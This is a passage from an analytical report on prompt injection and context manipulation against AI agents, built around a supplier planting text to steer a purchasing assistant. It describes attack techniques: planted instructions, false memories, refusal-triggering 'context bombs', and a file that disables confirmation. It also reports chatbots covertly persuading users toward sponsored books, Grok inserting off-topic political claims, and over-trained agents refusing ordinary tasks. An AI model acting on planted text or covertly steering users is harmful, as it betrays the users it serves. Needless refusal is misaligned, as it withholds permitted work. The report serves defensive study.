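Long jobs require builders to summarise some of the context and discard some of it. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. A simpler method is to delete old tool results, since the model rarely needs the raw text again. Agents can also write notes to a file and reload them later. While playing Pokémon, Claude used such notes to keep maps and running counts over thousands of steps. A main agent can also delegate a search to a sub-agent, which might read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one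 or two thousand.

### The same operation from different positions

Anthropic's aim is close to the definition of context manipulation, because builders and attackers both choose text to make a desired output more likely. In the notation of Patlan and colleagues, the builder arranges most of the context c and the attacker inserts δ, but the model computes P(a | c) in the same way. According to a post on Willison's blog, every token in the context affects the model's behaviour, "for better or worse". The techniques also overlap, with attackers' many-shot prompts, forged tags and false memories corresponding to builders' examples, section tags and saved notes.

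| | Builder | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Works for the assistant's owner and can write in the system role | Has no right to direct the assistant; the text usually arrives as tool output |
| Purpose | Wants good results on every request | Wants one particular result, as often as possible |
| View of the whole context | Can usually record each call in full | Sees the planted text and guesses the rest |
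| Control over assembly | Chooses what enters, in what order, and what to drop | Chooses the planted words and waits for the harness to load them |
| Feedback | Reads failures, revises and tests again | Often learns nothing unless an order or a leaked file arrives |

The last three differences are matters of degree. Builders don't always see the whole context. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that the Antigravity agent adds a system prompt that its user can neither see nor control. An attacker, meanwhile, can install an open-source harness and practise the attack on the same model. Birch could learn a lot this way, though it still wouldn't know the manager's request or her stored notes.

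Authority and purpose separate a builder from an attacker. Differences in the other three rows, such as record-keeping and rehearsal, mostly affect how often each succeeds.

### How reliable does each have to be?

With a success rate of 0.2%, Birch would still get about 20 successes from 10,000 visits to its page. But an instruction to check delivery dates would be useless to the manager if it worked that rarely.

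The difference comes from who pays for the failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct order saves the manager £20 worth of time and a wrong one costs £1,000 to undo. If p is the share of correct orders, using the assistant is worthwhile only if

20p > 1,000(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 98%. Birch's failures cost it almost nothing, as long as nobody notices the text. If each extra order brings £200 in profit and editing the page costs £300, 10,000 visits pay for the work at any success rate above 0.015%. At 0.2%, the 20 orders bring in £4,000.

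Long tasks raise the builder's requirement further. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes the job correctly only 82% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't recover from them. To complete 99% of jobs correctly, it must get each step right 99.95% of the time.

The average of 20 successes says little about what happens to any particular page, because the readers may be near-identical systems. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two readers, the standard deviation of the number of successes among N readers is

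√(N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where p is now the attack's success rate. With 10,000 readers and p at 0.2%, the standard deviation is 4.5 if the outcomes are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 45. The table shows three cases with the same average.

| How the 10,000 outcomes are related | Average successes | Chance of none | Successes when the page works |
|---|---|---|---|
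| Independent | 20 | About 2 in a billion | Usually 11 to 29 |
| The page has a 1% chance of suiting the current version of a shared system, and then steers 20% of readers | 20 | 99% | About 2,000 |
| All readers respond alike | 20 | 99.8% | 10,000 |

If every copy of a model responds to a page in the same way, an untested page will work on all of them or none. This correlation also makes testing more valuable, because a wording that works on the attacker's own copy will work on everyone else's. If each new wording had an independent 0.2% chance of working, an attacker who tried 500 of them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

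Correlation makes a long period without incidents weak evidence of safety for the builder, because the first page that successfully manipulates the assistant could affect every customer at once. It also means that one correction could protect them all. Real assistants fall between the first and last rows, because they share models and system prompts but have different users, memories and random draws.

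### When are the same words an attack?

None of these calculations determines whether a piece of text is legitimate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) argues that legitimacy depends on the circumstances in which the agent acts. An instruction to delete a file is legitimate if the user is clearing out a folder, but it's an attack if a stranger planted it in a document. A filter that checks only the words has to block both or allow both.

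They call an action secure if it meets four conditions:

- Task alignment: the system may pursue the user's goal, and the run so far still serves that goal.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves the goal.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user.
- Data isolation: information goes only to places where its source has permission to send it.

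Siu and colleagues allow an exception to the third condition. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but it serves the user's goal. They therefore define indirect prompt injection as a failure of both source authorisation and action alignment. By this definition, "order forty chairs from Birch" is a task when the manager types it, but it becomes an attack if it appears on Birch's page during a comparison.

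The exception causes a problem in their formal definition. The third condition requires that

s ∈ S_auth or H_a = 1

where s is the source of the instruction, S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and H_a is 1 if the action serves the user's goal. But the second condition already requires H_a to be 1. Whenever an action meets the second condition, it automatically meets the third, so the source of an instruction never changes the verdict.

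In an example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's stored cards to use for the ingredients. They call this a breach because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves her goal. Under their formula, however, the same case would count as secure.

The example is more convincing than the published formula, which would accept a hidden instruction to recommend Birch because either supplier would fit the request. A better condition would be that the source has authority over the specific choice its text is meant to control. A recipe has some authority over oven temperatures but none over payment cards. Birch has authority over how it describes its own chairs, but not over which supplier the assistant recommends.

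The framework also relies on knowing which inputs caused an action, which no current method can reliably determine. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each input as either an instruction or not, although influence is a matter of degree. They also assume that one agent works for one user, and they exclude attacks that only stop a system from working.

### An operator who works against the user

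The company that deploys an assistant, called its operator, normally writes the system prompt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when an operator writes that prompt to serve its sponsors. In two experiments, 2,012 people who regularly read eBooks chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either ordinary search or a chatbot running one of five models.

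| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second row is the fairest baseline for the persuasion instruction because the third row differs from it only in that instruction. Participants who noticed no bias received an accuracy score of zero. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

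Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it didn't differ significantly between conditions. So although the chatbot redirected people's choices, the experiments don't show that people ended up with books they valued less. At least some people rejected the influence once they knew about it. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group.

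Users can add text to resist an operator. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much after the operator gently nudged them to. The strongest user prompt tested in the paper cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models.

These experiments show what an operator could do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the main platforms' documentation describes labelled ads that users can distinguish from the answer. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft also state that sponsored content should not influence ordinary answers.

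The book experiment would probably not count as a breach under the framework by Siu and colleagues, because the instruction came from an authenticated source and recommending a sponsored book still helps the user find something to read. Their definition of direct prompt injection covers a user who tries to override the operator, but they have no matching category for an operator who works against the user.

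A model's developer can set limits on both builders and attackers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes operators and users as "principals", people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to deceive users in ways they would object to, whatever the operator's prompt contains. So an operator can be the system's legitimate builder and still an adversary to its user. Hidden persuasion also fails the test of whether the user would still accept the influence if she understood it.

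### An employee who changes the prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes an exchange in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

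xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and had got around the company's review process. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar answer when she sent Grok a photo from a dog show. She noticed that its replies to different people made nearly identical points, although chatbot answers normally vary.

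According to xAI, the employee had an attacker's purpose, but they also had a builder's access to the system prompt. A planted web page affects only agents that visit it, and it carries little authority. The employee's edit reached every conversation that used the prompt, and it did so in the system role. The outcomes were therefore strongly correlated, which helped outsiders notice the edit within hours.

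A check on roles would have found nothing wrong, because the text was in the right place. Siu and colleagues define an authenticated source as a user or system process that is currently authenticated, but an employee can be properly logged in without having permission to make a particular change. Their action alignment condition would catch the baseball reply, since farm attacks have nothing to do with batting statistics. It might miss a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa. Golbeck thought the person who made the change had probably intended an edit like that and made a mistake.

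How to classify the case depends on whether xAI's explanation is true. If a manager had approved the change, it would be another case of an operator steering its users. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives reasons for doubt, including an incident that February, when xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. The Decoder also reports that Grok's answers about the two men had softened by April even though, according to xAI, the prompt hadn't changed. Publishing prompts therefore lets readers see edits like the one in May, but not changes to the model itself.

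### A defender who plants text for intruders

The security company Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy files and passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. Its July 2026 working paper, *Context Bombs*, describes adding text designed to make an intruder's AI agent stop. For Western models, the text referred to dangerous biological topics. For Chinese models running on Chinese services, it was written in Chinese and referred to subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Tracebit often combined these references with ordinary prompt injection techniques, such as urgent notes addressed to the agent.

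Tracebit built a cloud account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses that each opened a path for an attack. It gave agents based on five models a low-privilege login and told them to explore and do as much as they could without destroying anything. Some of the 152 runs used a clean account, and the others used one with a single decoy secret containing the text.

| Result, averaged over the five models | Clean account | With the planted text |
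|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained that access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 went from gaining administrator access in 93% of runs to gaining it in none. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed a path still fell from 80% to 22%. Every run that completed a path also set off the canary.

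The effect is large, but Tracebit tested its own idea and now offers the feature to customers. If it divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition, and zero successes in 15 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. Tracebit also excluded runs that failed for reasons it considered unrelated, such as an unavailable model.

A bigger weakness is that the clean account had no decoy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the results, mentions an earlier finding that agents did less damage when warned they might be facing deception. A decoy alone might also make an agent somewhat suspicious. A third set of runs, with harmless text in the same decoy, would have separated the two effects.

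Tracebit hasn't tested any OpenAI models or models without safety training, and it expects attackers to adapt. The planted text could also stop a company's own agent if that agent read a secret containing it.

The intruder's agent works for the intruder, so the planted text is an outsider's attempt to control it. Stopping doesn't serve the intruder's goal either, so the text meets Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection. But under their framework, the intruder's own request would also be at fault if breaking into the account is a goal the system shouldn't pursue. The framework also excludes attacks that only stop an agent. Its conditions describe whether an agent is secure for its user, not whether that user deserves the protection.

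The defender has authority over the account where the text is stored, which makes planting it justifiable, though it's still context manipulation. According to Cox, malware authors used the technique first, adding text to their programs to mislead AI tools inspecting them or make those tools refuse to continue. The same refusal-triggering sentence can therefore help a criminal hide malware or a company stop a break-in.

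### What the builder adds, an outsider may be able to write

Builders have good reasons to give an agent more sources and a longer memory. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, removing stale material from the context improved agents' performance on search tasks by 29%, and by 39% when combined with a memory tool. Removing stale material also cut token use by 84% in a 100-round web search.

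Each outside source also puts another author's text in the model's context. If each page independently has a 1% chance of containing planted text, an assistant that reads two pages has about a 2% chance of encountering some, and one that reads ten has nearly a 10% chance. But the additional honest pages may improve its recommendation, so reading fewer isn't always safer for the manager.

Fetching information only when needed keeps an agent's context small, but it lets outsiders influence what the agent opens. Anthropic points out that agents use file names, folder structures and timestamps to judge which files are relevant. Whoever names the files in a shared folder can make one look important before the agent reads it.

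Discarding text can work for or against an attacker. If the harness deletes Birch's page after the comparison, the page can't influence the later call that drafts the order. But if the model has already written "Birch is the approved supplier" in its summary, the false claim remains and the page that would reveal its origin is gone. Sub-agents involve a similar trade-off, because the main agent never reads the planted instruction but may receive the resulting conclusion as the sub-agent's finding.

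How an agent's memory is designed matters as much as whether the agent has memory at all. In MPBench, the agent that saved to memory more readily and reloaded it in every session was the easier one to poison.

Customers want agents with the riskiest combination of abilities. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* uses Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The manager's assistant can do all three, because it knows her office's requirements, reads suppliers' pages and sends orders. If it couldn't read the pages, it couldn't compare the chairs. If it couldn't send anything, the manager would have to place the order herself, and Birch could still influence which supplier she chose.

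## What reduces the risk, and what does each defence cost?

Most defences let the manager's assistant keep reading suppliers' pages and sending orders. They make planted text less likely to steer the model, control which text gets into the context, or limit what a steered model can do.

### Marking text and ranking instructions

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. In spotlighting, the harness puts delimiters around outside text to show the model where that text begins and ends. In sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that it is the last thing the model reads.

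*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first two columns show averages over five kinds of ready-made attack, and the last row shows the researchers' own training method.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Task completed with no attack |
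|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON, a detector that runs the agent twice | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL, a fixed plan | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE, training on varied attacks | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

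Spotlighting hardly helped. Sandwiching halved the attack success rate, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack. The last column covers 97 tasks, so a difference of one percentage point is about one task.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training the model itself to make the distinction by giving priority to instructions from higher roles, which they called the instruction hierarchy. According to Li and colleagues, current models apply this ranking when instructions conflict or when text in a low role asks for something critical or highly risky. A model should therefore reject an instruction on Birch's page to place an order without approval, because it conflicts with instructions from a higher role and asks for a high-risk action.

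One successor is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with the hierarchy built into its training. He et al. attacked it on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using a program that could rewrite the attack text up to 248 times per task, and succeeded on 37. They didn't test a version of the model without the hierarchy, so the result doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped. Further training with PIPETTE reduced the number of successful attacks from 37 to 4.

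### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a developer runs an automated attacker against a model, collects the attacks that work and trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. The result of one study, *PIPETTE*, is narrower than Help Net Security's summary of it suggests. In November 2026, the site reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks ended up easier to hijack.

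He and colleagues used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They trained two models on each collection, using two training methods. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each trained agent and recorded the highest success rate.

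| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying recorded good behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying recorded good behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons. But each rate comes from only 40 tasks, and only the first comparison shows a difference of more than two tasks. All the agents compared were trained, so the results also don't show that training made any of them easier to hijack.

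Nor is a large collection harmful in itself. PIPETTE's own attack tool gathered the most attacks on both models, 8,299 and 2,112, and training on them gave the lowest rates in all four settings, between 2.5 and 20%. He and colleagues think variety makes the difference. An ordinary attack tool that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, earns the same reward for repeating it in new words. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks into techniques and adds a second reward:

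bonus = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − E)

E ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the techniques already found explain the new attack. A working attack that rephrases a known trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while one with a new trick might earn 0.8. A language model grades the attacks, so what counts as a technique depends partly on its judgement. The collections also differed in size and sampling, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

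Training an agent to resist attacks can make it too cautious to finish ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of tasks before training, but only 15 to 16% after it had learned from recorded behaviour on the two older collections. With reinforcement learning it completed 26 to 30%. One possible reason is that the standard reward is all or nothing. An agent that ignores the planted text but stops before finishing gets zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

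PIPETTE also scores each token. During training, the developer knows which text is planted and can ask how likely the model would be to produce a token under two different instructions:

token score = log P(token | told to ignore the planted text) − log P(token | told to follow it)

Suppose the model is about to name a payment account. If the attacker's account has a probability of 2% under the first instruction and 60% under the second, its score is −3.4, and training makes that token less likely. With this method added, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of the tasks. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 70% to 5% and lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by one percentage point.

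The attacker in these tests was a small model, with 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker would probably do better. The same caution applies to CrAIBench, where fine-tuning nearly eliminated a fixed set of memory attacks.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a separate, smaller model that classifies text before the agent uses it. If it flags Birch's page, the harness discards the page, including the prices and delivery dates the agent needs. This explains why, in the first table, PIGuard stopped most attacks but the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks.

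MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, not the user. The second run takes extra compute, and MELON can block legitimate calls that depend on what the agent has read.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains planted text, and a detector catches every such page but also flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag about ten clean pages for every attack. If the harness discards every flagged page, the manager's comparison will leave out some honest suppliers.

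### When the attacker adapts

Most of these rates are for attacks that weren't written to defeat the specific defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks revised to defeat each one, using a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

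Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and from 2% to 96% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. PIGuard did better than the other detectors, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

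Adding layers of defence reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 5% of those it reads, only 0.5% should succeed if the two failures are independent. But an attacker can search for text that both evades the detector and gets the model to obey, which makes the failures occur together. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

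Their attackers had large computing budgets and, in the tests on detectors, could see the detector's confidence score. Birch would have neither advantage. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so 95% isn't a forecast for a typical web page. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The strength of the attacker also explains why published results can look contradictory. In tests by He and colleagues, a genetic search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against a version of Meta-SecAlign, but it succeeded on only 17.5% when the underlying model had no defence.

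### Controlling what enters the context

A provenance label lets the harness treat text according to its origin, provided the label stays attached when the agent copies, summarises or saves the text. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that the label should record what influenced the text as well as where its characters came from. If Birch's page leads the assistant to note that Birch is the approved supplier, the note needs a label marking it as influenced by an outsider, even if the name matches an entry in the office's own records.

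In this design, the label stays attached to a memory whenever the system stores, retrieves or summarises it. If a note's label is missing or out of date, the system doesn't act on the note. The manager's assistant could still mention the note about Birch, but couldn't order chairs based on it.

The drawback is that labels spread to whatever the assistant writes after reading a supplier's page, since the page may have influenced it. A strict rule would therefore treat even a correct note about the manager's preferred warranty as untrusted if the assistant wrote it later in the same conversation. The harness could save only what the manager typed herself, or ask her to confirm each note, but she would then lose much of the convenience of automatic memory.

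Checking notes when the agent saves them is less strict. Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructions about what not to save worked well until the attacker adapted to them. A check when the note is saved can at least compare it with its source document, which may no longer be in the context months later.

Harnesses can also load less. If a harness stops loading the names of a project's files, nobody can use those names to reach the model, however persuasive the wording is. But a company can't decide which sources to remove if it doesn't know what its agent loads. For example, Aider puts the computer's language setting into the context after checking little more than its length and characters, so someone who can change that setting can add a sentence to the context.

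Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a context manifest. It would list every source the harness loads, with its role, scope and loading rules, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components. Their analysis shows that such a list is feasible. Listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand took them 40 hours. Their automated tool found 28 of 30 sources in Codex and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report. Vendors should be able to do better because they know their own code.

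A manifest would mainly help companies that want to disable sources they don't need, or check whether an update has added new ones. It wouldn't block anything by itself, and attackers could read it too.

### Keeping outside text from authorising an action

Designs in this group assume the model may be steered. CaMeL, from 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for instance to fetch both suppliers' pages, extract the prices and warranties, and compare them. A second model reads the pages but can't use any tools. An instruction on Birch's page can't add an order to the program, because the first model wrote the program before the page was fetched.

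In the first table, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 33% to under 2%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. A fixed plan works poorly when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next.

Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each action just before it happens. Suppose the manager has chosen Alder and approved an order for forty chairs at up to £6,000. The assistant still has both suppliers' pages in its context, and Birch's page claims that the finance department has approved Birch instead. Applied to this order, Santos-Grueiro's design would work as follows:

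1. The model proposes an order. The software converts it into a standard record, called an action manifest, with separate fields for the supplier, quantity, price, payment account, approval and any message to the supplier.
2. The gate, a program that follows fixed rules, checks where each field came from. The supplier and quantity must come from the manager's request, the account from the company's own register and the approval from its purchasing system. The price may come from Alder's page, but only after trusted code has confirmed that it is a number within the limit. That number can fill the price field and no other. The message may quote the page freely, because it has no effect on the order.
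3. The gate checks what the ordering system would actually do. If the supplier's form adds a yearly service contract by default, the result no longer matches what the manager authorised, and the gate rejects the order.
4. The gate checks separately whether an order should happen at all. The manager's approval created a permission for one order, with an expiry date.
5. The gate uses up that permission and issues a lease, a permit for this exact action. If planted text later persuades the model to repeat the order, no permission is left.
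6. The ordering tool runs only with the lease. If anyone changes the order after the checks, it no longer matches the manifest, and the gate rejects it.

If Birch's text leads the model to put Birch in the supplier field, the order fails at the second step, even if Birch is in the company's register. Birch's claim about finance also fails at that step, because the approval field can't be set from a web page.

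In 400 test runs on code repositories, agents behind the gate completed 231 tasks safely, and the gate let through no unauthorised action. In 73 runs the software couldn't interpret the agent's output, in 61 the action never received authorisation, and in 35 the agent did something permitted that didn't complete the task. These figures don't show how much the gate reduced the agents' usefulness, because they don't include a success rate for the same agents without it.

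A separate test shows that the protection didn't depend on the model. In 300 adversarial cases, open models proposed an action with at least one unauthorised field 196 times. Including the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67, and the gate blocked every such action in both conditions. But Santos-Grueiro counts an action as unauthorised if it breaks the written policy, which is the same policy the gate enforces. The result therefore shows that the gate follows the policy, but doesn't establish whether the policy is right.

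Writing those rules takes work. The tested policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and the code that checks values needed 141 tests. A first review found 18 mistakes, half of them serious, including policies that accepted an approval written in ordinary language. The gate also checks only the actions that pass through it, so an attacker could bypass it through one forgotten route to the ordering system.

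### When the right action depends on an outsider's text

The CXI example is easy because the manager had already chosen Alder. If she instead asked the assistant to order from whichever supplier has the longer warranty, the supplier field would have to depend on the contents of the two pages. A policy could allow this by accepting either company's name, but a false warranty claim on Birch's page could then lead the assistant to order from Birch without breaking any rule. If the policy doesn't let the pages determine the supplier, the manager has to choose it herself.

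*ARGUS* addresses this problem. Its benchmark has 40 tasks in which the agent must find a missing detail in outside text, such as the amount of the user's latest electricity bill. Each task comes with eight kinds of attack written to fit the material, making 320 attacked cases. In one, the attacker uses a note in the bill to ask for a second payment as a service charge.

ARGUS keeps a record of what the agent has read and done, and how each item led to the next. It first extracts three conditions from the user's request, and later text isn't allowed to change them. For the manager's request, the conditions might be that the assistant must buy chairs, buy forty of them, and use one of the two suppliers. A language model then labels each passage the agent reads as benign or anomalous. The claim that finance has approved Birch would be anomalous unless the assistant had consulted a record that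 supports it.

When the agent proposes an action, another check traces each detail to the passages it came from. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS tests whether the benign passages alone would support the same detail. It also compares the whole action with the three conditions. If the action fails either test, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini. The last column compares the number of tokens used with that of the unprotected agent.

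| Defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed with no attack | Task completed under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96× |
| Sandwiching | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% | 14.11× |
| Instruction to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.95× |
| ToolFilter: only tools the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81× |
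| InjecGuard, a detector | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| ACE, a plan made in advance | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26× |
| DRIFT, a plan with checks on deviations | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

MELON stopped the most attacks, but when there was no attack, the agent completed 26 of the 40 tasks with MELON, compared with 35 with ARGUS and 37 without a defence. None of the defences did much to help the agent complete the user's task under attack. Even with ARGUS, it completed only about a third of the attacked tasks, slightly fewer than with no defence. The manager clearly benefits when a defence blocks a bad order, but she may still not get her chairs.

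The people who wrote the attacks then rewrote them with full knowledge of ARGUS and its record of each failed attempt. The success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from messages passed between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. The writers submitted only one final version of each attack, so this was a much weaker test than the repeated searches by Nasr and colleagues. ARGUS also relies on language models to label passages and check evidence. Those models read the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to steer them too.

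*ARGUS* describes a failure that more tracing would not fix. A forged invoice contained the attacker's account number, and the agent had no other evidence about where to pay. The payment followed logically from the invoice, so ARGUS allowed it. It would accept an invented ten-year warranty on Birch's page for the same reason. To catch either falsehood, the system needs information from another source, such as a signed invoice, a register of suppliers' accounts or a copy of the warranty contract.

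### Limiting abilities and asking for approval

A simpler rule follows from Willison's trifecta. An agent that reads untrusted content shouldn't also have both private data and a way to send information out. If the manager's assistant reads suppliers' pages, it can know her office's budget or contact people to request quotes, but it shouldn't be able to do both.

The rule needs no detector and doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. But it mainly prevents data leaks, not biased recommendations or damage to files the agent has permission to change.

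A company can keep all three abilities by splitting the work between two agents. One reads the pages and reports the price, warranty length and delivery time. The other knows the budget and sends the order, but never sees the pages. The split fails if the first agent can write free text, because its report could pass Birch's instructions to the second. If the report can contain only three numbers for each supplier, Birch can still lie about a number but can't ask for the budget.

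The company could also require the manager to approve each order. Confirmation reduces mistakes, as OpenAI's workplace tests showed, but it's less effective against manipulation because an approval screen usually shows the action and not the reasons for it. An order for forty chairs from Birch looks normal to someone who asked for a comparison of Alder and Birch.

The screen also depends on the manager's attention. If she approves 50 harmless requests a week, she may not read the next one closely. Asking less often would help, but the software then has to decide which requests are risky. An attacker may also bypass the screen. In CrAIBench, some attacks used false memories that a transaction needed no confirmation, and in the demonstration with Cline, the attacker's file turned confirmation off.

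CXI deals with part of this by tying each approval to one exact action, so that nobody can change the order after the manager approves it. An approval screen would be more informative if it also showed where each detail came from, for example that the ten-year warranty appears only on Birch's own page. She could then phone Birch or ask for the contract, though that would use up some of the time the assistant saved her.

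### Can anyone solve it completely?

Some people, such as David C, doubt that a complete fix is possible because the architecture of language models has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect databases. Nasr and colleagues add that no number of failed attacks can prove a defence robust.

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen sharply in some developers' tests, to 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The lack of a hard boundary between roles doesn't set a minimum success rate. If the rate keeps falling, most attackers may find attacks not worth the effort, even if a few still succeed.

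The sceptics can reply that low attack success rates have misled people before. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had reported rates near zero, and Claude Code's Auto Mode had a perfect score before Rehberger designed a new kind of attack.

Optimists can answer that those 12 defences were mostly prompts, filters and specially trained models, tested in 2025. Leading developers now train their models against automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves write that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it creates new attacks during training, although they base this on image models and limit the claim to the kinds of attack used in training. PIPETTE's results with varied attacks also support this, but they cover only models of up to 27 billion parameters and a weak attacker.

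The structural argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee from the model alone, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk must be large. How much risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. An attack success rate that is tolerable for an agent that recommends restaurants may be far too high for one that makes payments.

A gate such as CXI can offer a firmer guarantee because it doesn't need the model to resist manipulation. But the guarantee covers only whether an action had proper authority, and it holds only if the policy is right and every route to an action passes through the gate. When the policy leaves a choice open, such as which of two permitted suppliers has the better chairs, the manager still depends on the evidence being true and on the model weighing it well.
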